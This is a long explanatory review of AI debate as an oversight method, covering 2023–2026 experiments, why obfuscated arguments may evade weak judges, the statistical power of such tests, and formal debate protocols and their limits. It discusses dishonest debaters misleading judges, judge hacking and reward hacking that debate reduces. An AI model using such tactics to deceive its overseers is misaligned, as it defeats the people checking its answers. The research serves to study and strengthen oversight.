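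The experimenters scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The F1 score for a verdict combines how often the judge is right when giving it with the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. A judge who approves everything gets a low macro-F1. If 60% of the solutions are correct, that judge has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

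| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution (without / with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
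| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution instead of relying on what the debaters said. The experimenters reviewed only a sample of the code transcripts.

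In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, so that ability alone was not enough for a pairing to succeed.

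Debate helped mainly because judges rejected more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the code tasks, so more computation alone does not explain the benefit. However, the improvement for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. A post about the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describes the result as "a mechanism and a diagnostic" and not a complete safety case.

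The Gemini pairing is especially useful to supporters because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight, while the debater could solve five times as many. Most earlier experiments had a much smaller ability gap. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so it acted more like an independent checker than an opponent with an assigned side. Removing the later rebuttals also made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

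In 2026, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether competition adds anything beyond a single critique. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, they imitated training without changing any model's weights. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. After each exchange, a weaker model acting as judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that it would side with the proposer. The experimenters could make the proposer more competitive by selecting the solutions the judge favoured, and the critic more competitive by selecting the most damaging critiques.

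When there was no critic, choosing solutions to programming problems to please the judge led the judge to approve more of them, but fewer were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference to the proposer's accuracy, so a prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. On the programming problems and puzzles, debate also did better than giving the proposer an equivalent amount of extra thinking.

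This differs from the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals had no effect. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues measured whether the judge labelled a given solution correctly, while Gould and colleagues measured whether selection led to better solutions. The main experiment by Gould and colleagues had only 28 questions across three kinds of task, and they say it cannot settle whether optimising the critic is useful.

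Together, the 2026 experiments give good reason to have a capable model criticise an answer before a weaker model judges it. They give less clear support to debate as theory describes it, where the extra power comes from many alternating moves by players trying to win. Supporters now also have some evidence from full reinforcement learning, because debate reduced reward hacking in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs.

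### Why obfuscated arguments may be rare

No experiment has measured how often capable debaters can build an obfuscated argument, so the claim that they rarely can depends on reasoning. One argument for the claim is that building one requires many plausible subclaims whose truth neither debater can determine, and ordinary questions usually involve fewer of these than questions about the factors of RSA-2048.

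Suppose a debater falsely claims that a character in a story betrayed a friend. The debater soon has to say when the betrayal happened, how the character knew enough to commit it, and why the friend behaved as if nothing had happened. Each answer must agree with the rest of the story, and an opponent who has read the story can look for a contradiction. The debaters may therefore run out of open questions before the false argument becomes too large to check.

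The honest side may also have better arguments available than the early human debaters used. If an answer depends on a chain of five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true, the whole chain has only a 59% chance of being sound. If the five claims are instead separate pieces of evidence, each with an independent 90% chance of pointing to the right answer, the majority will point to it about 99% of the time. An opponent who casts doubt on one claim undermines the whole argument in the first case but has little effect in the second.

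Many things that people know are supported by several short, independent arguments. Geologists can estimate the age of a rock from several radioactive elements that decay at different rates, and a historian can date a letter by its paper, its handwriting and the events it mentions. If most truths have this kind of support, an honest debater can present those arguments and leave the dishonest debater to explain why they all lead to the same conclusion. A single long argument with a hidden flaw would then look weaker, even if nobody could find the flaw.

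Supporters also have a fallback for cases where this fails. The research agenda behind Anthropic's 2023 experiments let a debate end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, so the judge would not have to accept an argument merely because nobody had refuted it. Michael and colleagues likewise hoped that judges would report uncertainty when arguments became too complex. Their judges were not yet reliable enough for this, because when they were at least 95% confident in a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time. The fallback also sacrifices completeness, since true answers that lack a short argument may be left undecided. This loss is small only if there are few such answers.

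Unsupervised translation is the main counterexample. A model can learn to translate between two languages from how words are used in large amounts of text in each, without ever seeing a sentence paired with its translation. Suppose two copies of the model debate the meaning of a foreign-language sentence before a judge who speaks only English. The debaters have no dictionary or bilingual text to quote. If the honest debater cites other sentences that use a disputed word, the judge needs those translated too, and the dishonest debater can dispute those translations.

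The model may still have excellent grounds for its answer. Suppose that 1,000 independent clues each multiply the odds in favour of the correct translation by 1.01. Together, they raise even odds to about 21,000 to 1. A debate may have room for only ten of them, which would raise the odds to about 1.1 to 1. The argument is stable, because the clues are independent and errors in a few of them would hardly matter, but the evidence is too spread out to show to the judge. Independent evidence is therefore not enough unless a few pieces of it are strong enough to persuade someone who sees only those.

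How much of an advanced AI system's knowledge resembles translation is an open question. Examples such as dating a rock or a letter make such cases seem rare, but they come from what people already know, and people tend to accept a claim only after someone has found an argument that others can follow. Discoveries that a model makes by combining millions of faint patterns have not been selected in this way. Short, independent arguments may therefore be less common among the claims for which people would most need debate.

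## The view that the experiments so far could not have shown the failure

The supportive results are weaker evidence if the experiments would have turned out much the same whether or not obfuscated arguments are a serious problem. Geoffrey Irving, who co-authored both the 2018 proposal and the 2025 prover-estimator rules, thinks much of the research has this weakness. In a comment on his post with Brown-Cohen about the newer rules, he wrote that later experiments, on debate and on other ways of supervising strong AI systems, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem." He thought that researchers had done too little practical work on the details as a result.

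Irving still wanted to pursue debate, through more experiments with human participants and datasets built to probe for obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes agreed, and asked for well-trained, better-informed judges who engage deeply with each debate.

A study is underpowered if it would probably miss the effect it is meant to detect. The usual cause is a small sample, but Irving's phrase "in various ways" suggests that he meant other causes too. He did not list them, but the four conditions set out earlier (an able debater, pressure to win, a suitable task and an informative answer key) are a reasonable guide to what they might be. A larger sample would not help if the failure never happens on the chosen task.

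### Why a debate about a short story is a poor test

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues hid science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, or several thousand words, from the judge. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. A program checked every quotation against the story, and the judge was told to trust only the quotations that passed.

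An obfuscated argument has a flaw that the opponent cannot find. Here the opponent has the whole story and can check any claim about it by rereading a few pages. Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. This made the answer key more reliable, but it also removed the questions on which a careful reader might be unable to see what was wrong with the false answer.

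The quotation checker also helps the honest side. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which its answer was true, and the judge could not tell. Their results therefore apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

The word limit matters less than the fact that claims about a story are easy to check. Each debater has 450 words in total. Barnes and Christiano's recipe produces 32 claims after five layers, which would leave 14 words for each. The honest argument for one of their physics puzzles had more than 60 claims, which would leave about seven words each. But a short debate can still contain an obfuscated argument if its claims are hard enough to check. For example, "No prime factor of this number is smaller than X" takes only a few words, and nobody can refute it.

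In the original game, the judge settles only the last small point in dispute, so a flaw can survive in branches that the debate never visits. Most experimenters dropped this structure. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, the judge evaluated the whole argument in a single transcript, with no tree of subclaims. According to the description of the design, this should make debate less brittle, but some questions would take an extreme amount of resources to resolve and others would perhaps be impossible. If the judge reads everything, there are no unvisited branches, and the hardest questions are left out.

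Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, found another sign that the tasks were too easy. They tested debate on grade-school arithmetic problems, giving the debaters, but not the judge, a calculator. As in earlier studies, extra turns made no significant difference. In theory, extra turns help only with more complex problems, so the questions may have been too simple for them to make a difference. If one exchange works as well as several, the experiment has not tested the long chains of argument in which obfuscation is supposed to arise.

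### Dishonest debaters who may not have been trying hard enough

Khan and colleagues obtained their dishonest debaters by prompting models already trained to be helpful and honest, then selecting the most persuasive of up to 16 arguments. They say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that are actually deceptive. Kenton and colleagues had the same concern about their 2024 experiments and proposed repeating them with models trained only to be helpful.

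Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues extend this criticism to their own benchmark and to all the earlier debate experiments they discuss. These experiments compare the rewards for simulated honesty and simulated dishonesty, so their results depend on whether current models can simulate both "reasonably well."

The doubt remains when the debaters are people, even though people are better liars than the early models were. Michael and colleagues had competitive debaters argue the dishonest side, ranked them on a leaderboard and showed them the correct answer after each debate so that everyone could improve. They still caution that the judges' high accuracy may be partly due to mistakes by the dishonest debaters, who may have missed a winning strategy or given up too easily.

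A dishonest debater's missed opportunities are hard to find afterwards. To show that the dishonest debater should have won, a researcher would have to invent a better strategy, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. Michael and colleagues classified errors only in the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, about two dozen of the 154. Most of the missed opportunities would be in the other 130 or so, where the judge was right. Michael and colleagues concluded that dishonest debaters need to be under much more pressure to find winning strategies, which might be practical only with AI systems that debate well.

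The table compares this experiment with four later ones. Carro and colleagues wrote *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

| Experiment | How a debater could expose a false answer | Limits on length | What pushed the dishonest side to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Quote the story | 750 characters a turn | A leaderboard for human debaters |
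| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Quote the story | 150 words an argument, three rounds | A prompt, then selection of the most persuasive argument |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | Find an input on which the program fails, or a mismatch in the puzzle | Two rounds of speeches | A prompt, with no requirement to defend an answer the model thought false |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Point out an error in the mathematics | 50 to 150 words for a critique, no word limit for the solution | Reinforcement learning |
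| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Explain facts about a little-known technology | 100 words a turn, three turns each | A prompt |

Anthropic's 2023 experiments and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had also trained debaters to win, but only on stories hidden from the judge. Each of these experiments removed one obstacle to showing the failure but kept another.

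### How many debates it would take

Suppose that an experiment does allow the failure, and that it happens in 2% of debates. The chance of seeing it at least once in n debates is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which first exceeds 95% at n = 149. Michael and colleagues' 154 human debates were therefore just enough, provided that someone reading the transcripts would have recognised an obfuscated argument. If readers recognised only half of them, the experiment would have needed 299 debates.

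Michael and colleagues blamed only one wrong verdict on a confusing debate. With one such case in 154, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A confusing debate is not necessarily an obfuscated one, and the figure covers only what their debaters could do.

Most studies compare error rates instead of looking for a particular kind of argument, and this requires far more debates. Khan and colleagues' human judges were wrong in about 12% of debates. Suppose that obfuscation would mislead judges in another 2%, raising the error rate to 14%. An experimenter compares debates in which the tactic is possible with debates in which it is not, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of debates needed in each condition is approximately

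(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.14 × 0.86 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.14 − 0.12)² ≈ 4,430

Rarer failures are much harder to detect this way:

| Share of verdicts that the failure turns from right to wrong | Debates needed to see it once, if readers always recognise it | Debates needed in each condition to detect it from the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 220 |
| 5% | 59 | 770 |
| 2% | 149 | 4,400 |
| 1% | 299 | 17,000 |

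None of the human experiments comes close to the figure in the last column for a failure in 2% of debates. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgements in their final test, spread over several conditions. Michael and colleagues had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which gave them at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 15 percentage points or more.

Counting verdicts can also make a study look larger than it is. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by model judges, but generated only 200 debates, counting each order of presentation separately. Having more judges read the same debate gives a better estimate of how persuasive it is, but doesn't give the debaters another chance to produce a rare argument.

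Researchers who can recognise the failure need only 149 debates, rather than nearly 8,900 across two conditions. An answer key that records only whether the verdict was right does not allow this reduction. It can also be less accurate than the experiment requires. Michael and colleagues estimate that flawed questions and answers alone would cause a perfect judge to be scored wrong in about 7.5% of cases, nearly four times the size of the failure in this example.

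### Beating a baseline or being almost always right

Barnes thinks that aiming for statistical significance has pushed researchers towards the wrong kind of experiment. Beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. She would rather ask whether the judge reached the right answer "with very high reliability." Irving replied that he had recently told Pfau that this higher standard set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones.

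The two standards require different amounts of judging. If a careful judge spends an hour on each debate, as some did in the physics experiments, comparing 12% with 14% would take almost 8,900 hours. Testing for high reliability takes far fewer debates. If a judge gets 29 independent debates right in a row, an experimenter can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, the target in the physics experiments. For an error rate below 5%, it takes 59 correct verdicts in a row. A good method could still fail this test by bad luck, because a judge who is right 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of judging 29 debates without an error. But each error would be worth studying, and with so few debates the experimenter would have time to do so.

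Knowing that debate beats a baseline still helps a developer choose between debate and what it would otherwise use. Elasky and colleagues make only this kind of claim, and they present a more accurate signal from a weaker judge as one prerequisite of a safety case.

Pfau's comments suggest why a modest improvement might be enough. He thinks experience with current models is already strong reason to expect that training on questions with checkable answers will carry over well enough to be useful on looser ones, such as which experiment to run next. On this view, debate has to make an already fairly reliable process more reliable, and its practical value depends mostly on the resources this takes. Barnes's standard makes more sense if debate is the main protection against a model that is trying to deceive its judge. A model that can win one debate in ten with a false answer has found a tactic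 worth repeating, even if judges did better on average than with a consultant.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to judge accuracy as a measure under either standard. They imagine a rule under which the AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on their arithmetic problems, so this rule would produce accurate verdicts with no supervision at all. They propose measuring how much better a debater does by arguing for the truth:

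log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after hearing an AI system argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the wrong answer after hearing the system argue for that one. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the difference log p(true) − log p(false) is about 0.29, using natural logarithms. If the judge believes whatever it hears, the difference is zero, however honest the system is.

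This measure separates the effect of the rules from the model's existing honesty, but it does not correct for poor lying. If the dishonest debater never tries its best argument, p(false) is too low and the rules look better than they are. High reliability can mislead in the same way, so Barnes's team advertised for people who believed they could win dishonestly.

### How to weigh a failure that no experiment has shown

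Supporters of debate can fairly reply that if every good result is attributed to weak debaters or easy questions, no result could count in debate's favour, and the predicted failure begins to look unfalsifiable. Researchers could dismiss good results for almost any safety method on the same grounds. At some point, repeated failure to find a problem ought to reduce concern about it.

How much an experiment that finds no problem should lower someone's estimate that the problem exists depends on how likely the experiment was to find it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that obfuscated arguments are a serious obstacle. If an experiment that would reveal such an obstacle 80% of the time finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 17%. If the experiment would have revealed it only 5% of the time, their estimate should fall to about 49%. Ten independent experiments of the second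 kind that all found nothing would bring it down to about 37%, but experiments that share the same easy task are not independent, so repeating them adds little.

The argument about power weakens the reassurance from the language-model experiments, but it isn't evidence that the failure is common. Someone who accepts Irving's criticism is left with roughly the estimate of how common it is that they had before those experiments. That estimate rests on the theory and on the human physics debates, for which the evidence is thin. Irving's position is falsifiable as long as its supporters say in advance which experiment should produce the failure and accept a negative result.

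Debate could have failed the existing experiments, and in the earliest reading experiments it did. Arcadia Alignment argued in 2026 that if training on debate does not help with checkable tasks, it almost certainly will not help with tasks that are hard to check. It described positive results from its own best-of-N method as necessary but not sufficient. On that reasoning, the experiments have ruled out some ways debate might have been useless, but they provide much less evidence about whether it withstands a determined liar.

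### What still holds in late 2026

Some of these criticisms are out of date, because not all debate experiments now use weak models and some train the debaters to win. Elasky and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which write and check technical arguments far better than the models of 2023 and 2024. Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters to win on mathematics problems that the debaters had not yet mastered.

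However, no experiment in the table combines the two advances. The trained debaters were smaller, older models of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, while the strongest debaters were only prompted, not trained. The leading models of late 2026 can write technical arguments many pages long, but each debater in Carro and colleagues' experiment had only 300 words.

It is also still hard to get a model to defend a falsehood properly. Carro and colleagues, who used Claude Opus 4.5, had to add a rule that each debater keep to one consistent line of reasoning, because they feared that the model's training in truthfulness would otherwise lead both debaters to the same position in different words. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a reader objected that letting the critic agree with the solution made the format "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the respondent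 agreed that it was not adversarial.

Word limits will be hard to remove because they serve other purposes. Khan and colleagues imposed them partly because model judges favour longer arguments, and Carro and colleagues wanted to keep human judges' attention. Kenton and colleagues needed them to prevent judge hacking, but acknowledge that they also prevent a critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth. Without a limit, a long and complicated argument could develop, but its length alone might persuade the judge, and the experimenter would learn little about whether anyone could have refuted it.

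The use of an answer key has changed least across these experiments. Kenton and colleagues compared only the final answer with the reference answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counted as a success. They also say they do not fully understand which forms of reward hacking are prevented by debate, or how those forms appear in individual solutions.

The claim that the experiments could not have shown the failure is too strong for programming problems. Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrate obfuscation with a software change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer cannot say where they are, and very likely the author cannot either. Competition programs are much shorter, but they can have the same defect on a small scale. In two of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling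 wrong programs from right ones. Some of the wrong programs may have contained a bug that neither the proposer nor the critic could have found with the effort available, which is enough to meet the definition of an obfuscated argument. Others may have contained an ordinary bug that a slightly more careful critic would have caught. Test cases show that a program is wrong but not which of these kinds of bug it has, so the failure may already be in the results, unidentified.

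## The view that better debate rules remove the failure

If the rules of debate made obfuscated arguments lose even when nobody could find the flaw, developers would not need to know how often models produce such arguments. Since 2023, a small group of theorists, including Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, has been looking for such rules. They want to prove that the honest debater wins even when both sides have limited computing power. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares this aim to cryptography, where designers prove that a protocol is secure under stated assumptions.

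The proofs treat human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers any yes-or-no question in one step and gives no reasons. The debaters can predict many of its answers because models learn a lot about human judgement in training. Only the questions that a real person has to answer count towards the amount of human supervision needed.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the simplest rules:

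1. The first debater writes out all its reasoning, in steps that a person could check.
2. The opponent points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. A person checks only that step. If it is wrong, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the first debater wins.

An honest opponent can find a false step by predicting the human verdict on each step. For reasoning of T steps, this takes work on the order of T log T, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. If a model drafted a long legal contract, a person would have to read only a few disputed sentences.

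People don't always agree, so another version of the rules uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if roughly three quarters of them see such a flaw. This version can require many human judgements when small errors in them add up. If an error in the judgements can change the probability of the final answer by up to K times as much, the number of human judgements grows with K². The rules then save effort only when K is small compared with the square root of T.

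These rules prevent obfuscation by requiring the complete argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, for a software change, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. The complete argument may be too long to write, but letting the debater expand only the disputed parts makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Asking the opponent for estimates

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, lets the debaters expand only part of the argument. Bob, the opponent, now estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

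1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that she is right. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob's estimate is higher.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules compare what these new estimates imply about the claim with Bob's earlier estimate. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses.
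5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim.
6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice gains if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.

Suppose Alice truthfully says that a drug works, and Bob falsely gives this a 30% chance. Alice cites three sound trials and says that the drug works if at least two of them are sound. If Bob admits that all three are sound, he contradicts his 30% and is penalized for the difference. He can stay consistent by claiming a 70% chance that two of the three are faulty, with each pair equally likely. But this puts each trial's chance of being sound at only 53%. Alice picks any trial, a person confirms that it is sound, and Bob is penalized for an estimate that was 47 percentage points too low.

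Now suppose that Alice's answer is false. She supports it with ten subclaims that must all be true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can give her answer no chance of being right and each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, since exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice has no better estimate, so whichever subclaim she picks, she cannot predict whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and on average she gains nothing. When Bob had to find the false subclaim himself, he had only a one in ten chance of choosing it.

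### What the proof assumes and guarantees

The proof shows that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce estimates that she cannot tell from the truth on average, without using much more computation than she does. The construction starts with uninformative estimates and corrects them wherever Alice's strategy could detect an error, which takes only a limited number of corrections. Nobody could carry it out, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will produce him.

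The bound on Bob's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. The factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten, so the proof is useful only if Alice divides each claim into a few subclaims.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A reader of the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same model or similar models. If Alice were much stronger or very different, she might use arguments that Bob could not defend against.

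The other main assumption is that honest arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most

ρ × ε

In the drug example, Bob had to be 47 points wrong about the trials to be 70 points wrong about the drug, so ρ is 1.5. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

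With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering nearly all of them correctly.

This average-case guarantee covers a distribution of questions, so the debate on any particular question may not show who was right. It also assumes that Bob can adapt to Alice's strategy, since the Bob who defeats one dishonest Alice may not defeat another. In what game theorists call a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as possible.

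### Rejecting sensitive arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published rules that cover the same kinds of problem with stronger guarantees. Under these rules, everyone agrees before the debate on how the answers to subclaims determine the answer to the main claim.

1. Alice answers the question, divides it into subclaims and gives an answer to each. She loses immediately if these answers don't lead to her main answer.
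2. Bob calculates how sensitive the main answer is to errors in the others. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that follow from the same calculation. They then repeat the process for that subclaim.
4. At the bottom level, a person checks the one remaining subclaim, and Alice loses if her answer to it is wrong.

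Li and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote. Alice has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept her claim if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Alice says two thirds of them meet both conditions.

If her claim is false, at most half of the papers really support it, so she must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. Bob picks a paper at random from the two thirds on her list. His chance of picking one of the false entries is at least

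(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of 99 papers support her. One false entry would be enough to reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, he can point out that the argument is too sensitive and win without checking any. The same calculation for other majorities among 99 papers shows how quickly a wider margin helps:

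| Papers Alice lists as supportive | Fewest false entries if her claim is false | Chance that one random check finds a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

Li and colleagues extend this beyond majority votes with *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure from the theory of how many queries an algorithm needs. It equals ρ, and is 4 when two thirds of the papers are said to support the claim and 50 when 50 of 99 are.

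Debate saves more human judgements with each added level of subclaims. If Alice divides each claim into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. With a sensitivity of 4 at each level, one debate has at least a 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, chance of catching a false answer. Repeating the debate 191 times, with one human judgement each time, raises that chance to at least 95%. With six levels, there are about 940 billion claims at the bottom, and one debate has at least a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching a false answer.

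When every subclaim has to be true, the sensitivity is as high as the number of branches. In Barnes and Christiano's recipe, each claim needs both of the claims that support it, so both numbers are 2. The rules set a limit that excludes such arguments.

Bob now only needs to understand how the main answer depends on the subclaims, not which of them are false or even how likely they are to be true. If that relationship is simple enough, as in a majority vote, an ordinary computer program could do his job.

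The new guarantee is worst-case, so it holds for every individual question, provided the players repeat the debate often enough. Bob can also use the same strategy regardless of what Alice does, and honesty is each player's best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable and tractable than in prover-estimator debate.

The guarantee still depends on the agreed way of combining subclaims. If journals rarely publish results that count against a claim, most published papers might support it even though it is false. Alice could then win by describing every paper accurately.

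### A limit on what any rules can achieve

Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better while human judgement remains a *black box*, meaning that the debaters and the judge can ask for verdicts but can't examine the process that produces them. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels, a method with an error rate of at most ε must ask at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. For three levels with a sensitivity of 4 and an error rate of 5%, that is at least 58 questions.

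The proof starts with a true claim and any method that uses m questions. Some set of bottom-level answers would make the claim false if they were all reversed, but the chance that any of the m questions is about one of them is at most m/ρ^d. If none is, the method gets the same answers whether the claim is true or false, so it cannot distinguish the two cases. This holds even when Bob is honest, works with the judge and can see the entire argument in advance.

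The black-box assumption is essential. Some results in complexity theory allow a weak checker to verify very long computations, but they use the exact code of the computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that these results are false when the computation depends on a black box. Applying similar methods to human judgement would require reading its code, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether some weaker form of access would help.

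The proof also allows any bottom-level answer to be wrong independently of the others, but real subjects have more structure. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes gave the example of a proof that a primality test works. The proof may be long and sensitive, but the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is correct. She hoped for rules that could distinguish this case from one where the debaters don't know where to look. The lower bound doesn't rule out such rules if they can use what the debaters know about how the claims are connected.

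If an argument is stable enough for random checks to expose a lie, a second debater may add little. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, gives rules under which a single AI system can prove its answer to a checker with access to human judgement. According to Li and colleagues, one version of these rules requires the answer to stay the same when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong, which is a special case of stability. The two sets of rules cover different problems, however, because Chen, Kalai and Xi assume that the whole computation is laid out at the start.

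### The true claims that these rules reject

Barnes's main objection is that the hard part was recognising the honest arguments among the sensitive ones, not excluding sensitive arguments. She praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but doubted that it solved the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano. She also called the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* "a bit misleading."

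Under Li and colleagues' rules, a debater can lose with a correct mathematical proof. If Alice's proof has 100 steps, all of which are needed, and the limit on ρ is 4, she loses immediately.

Under the prover-estimator rules, Bob can defeat Alice with the same estimates he would use against a false proof. He says that the theorem has no chance of being true and that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 99% chance of being right, so his estimates are consistent. When Alice picks a step and a person confirms it, Bob's estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point.

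With one level of subclaims, this lie leaves Alice with a reward of 0.01. If Bob had been honest, she would have earned 1/4², or about 0.06, so Bob does better by lying. Raising ρ to 100 would make honesty Bob's best choice again, but Alice's reward for a correct answer would fall to 1/100², or 0.0001, which might be too small to train on.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the rules need stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe, because dishonest arguments lose whether or not they are stable. If the debaters can't find stable arguments that they understand, Alice's average reward will fall below a known threshold, so developers can tell that training has failed. Irving agreed with Barnes that the paper should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. Pfau was less sure, because people who had thought obfuscation let false answers win should find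 the result important.

They also have reasons to think the loss might be acceptable. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on many uncertain human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most of the sensitive arguments will be mathematical, so debaters could prove those parts in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on messier evidence.

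This division works well for a theorem or a review of medical trials, but not for a contract. "This contract contains no clause that would harm the client" is false if even one clause is harmful, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. Deciding what a clause means requires human judgement, so the claim can't be proved in Lean. The doubly-efficient rules can handle the claim if the contract and the reasoning behind it are short enough to write out in full. Otherwise, none of these methods can establish that the contract is safe, even when it is.

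Some sensitive arguments can be made stable by adding enough independent evidence for each claim at the bottom and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving adapt this method from John von Neumann.

But the rules provide no way to check whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that used the same faulty dataset may be counted as ten votes when they should count as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that when an argument gets its stability from voting, independence is necessary for safety as well as usefulness. A false claim could win if its evidence only appeared to be independent, so the assurance that unstable arguments can only make debate less useful doesn't apply here.

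### What experiments should measure

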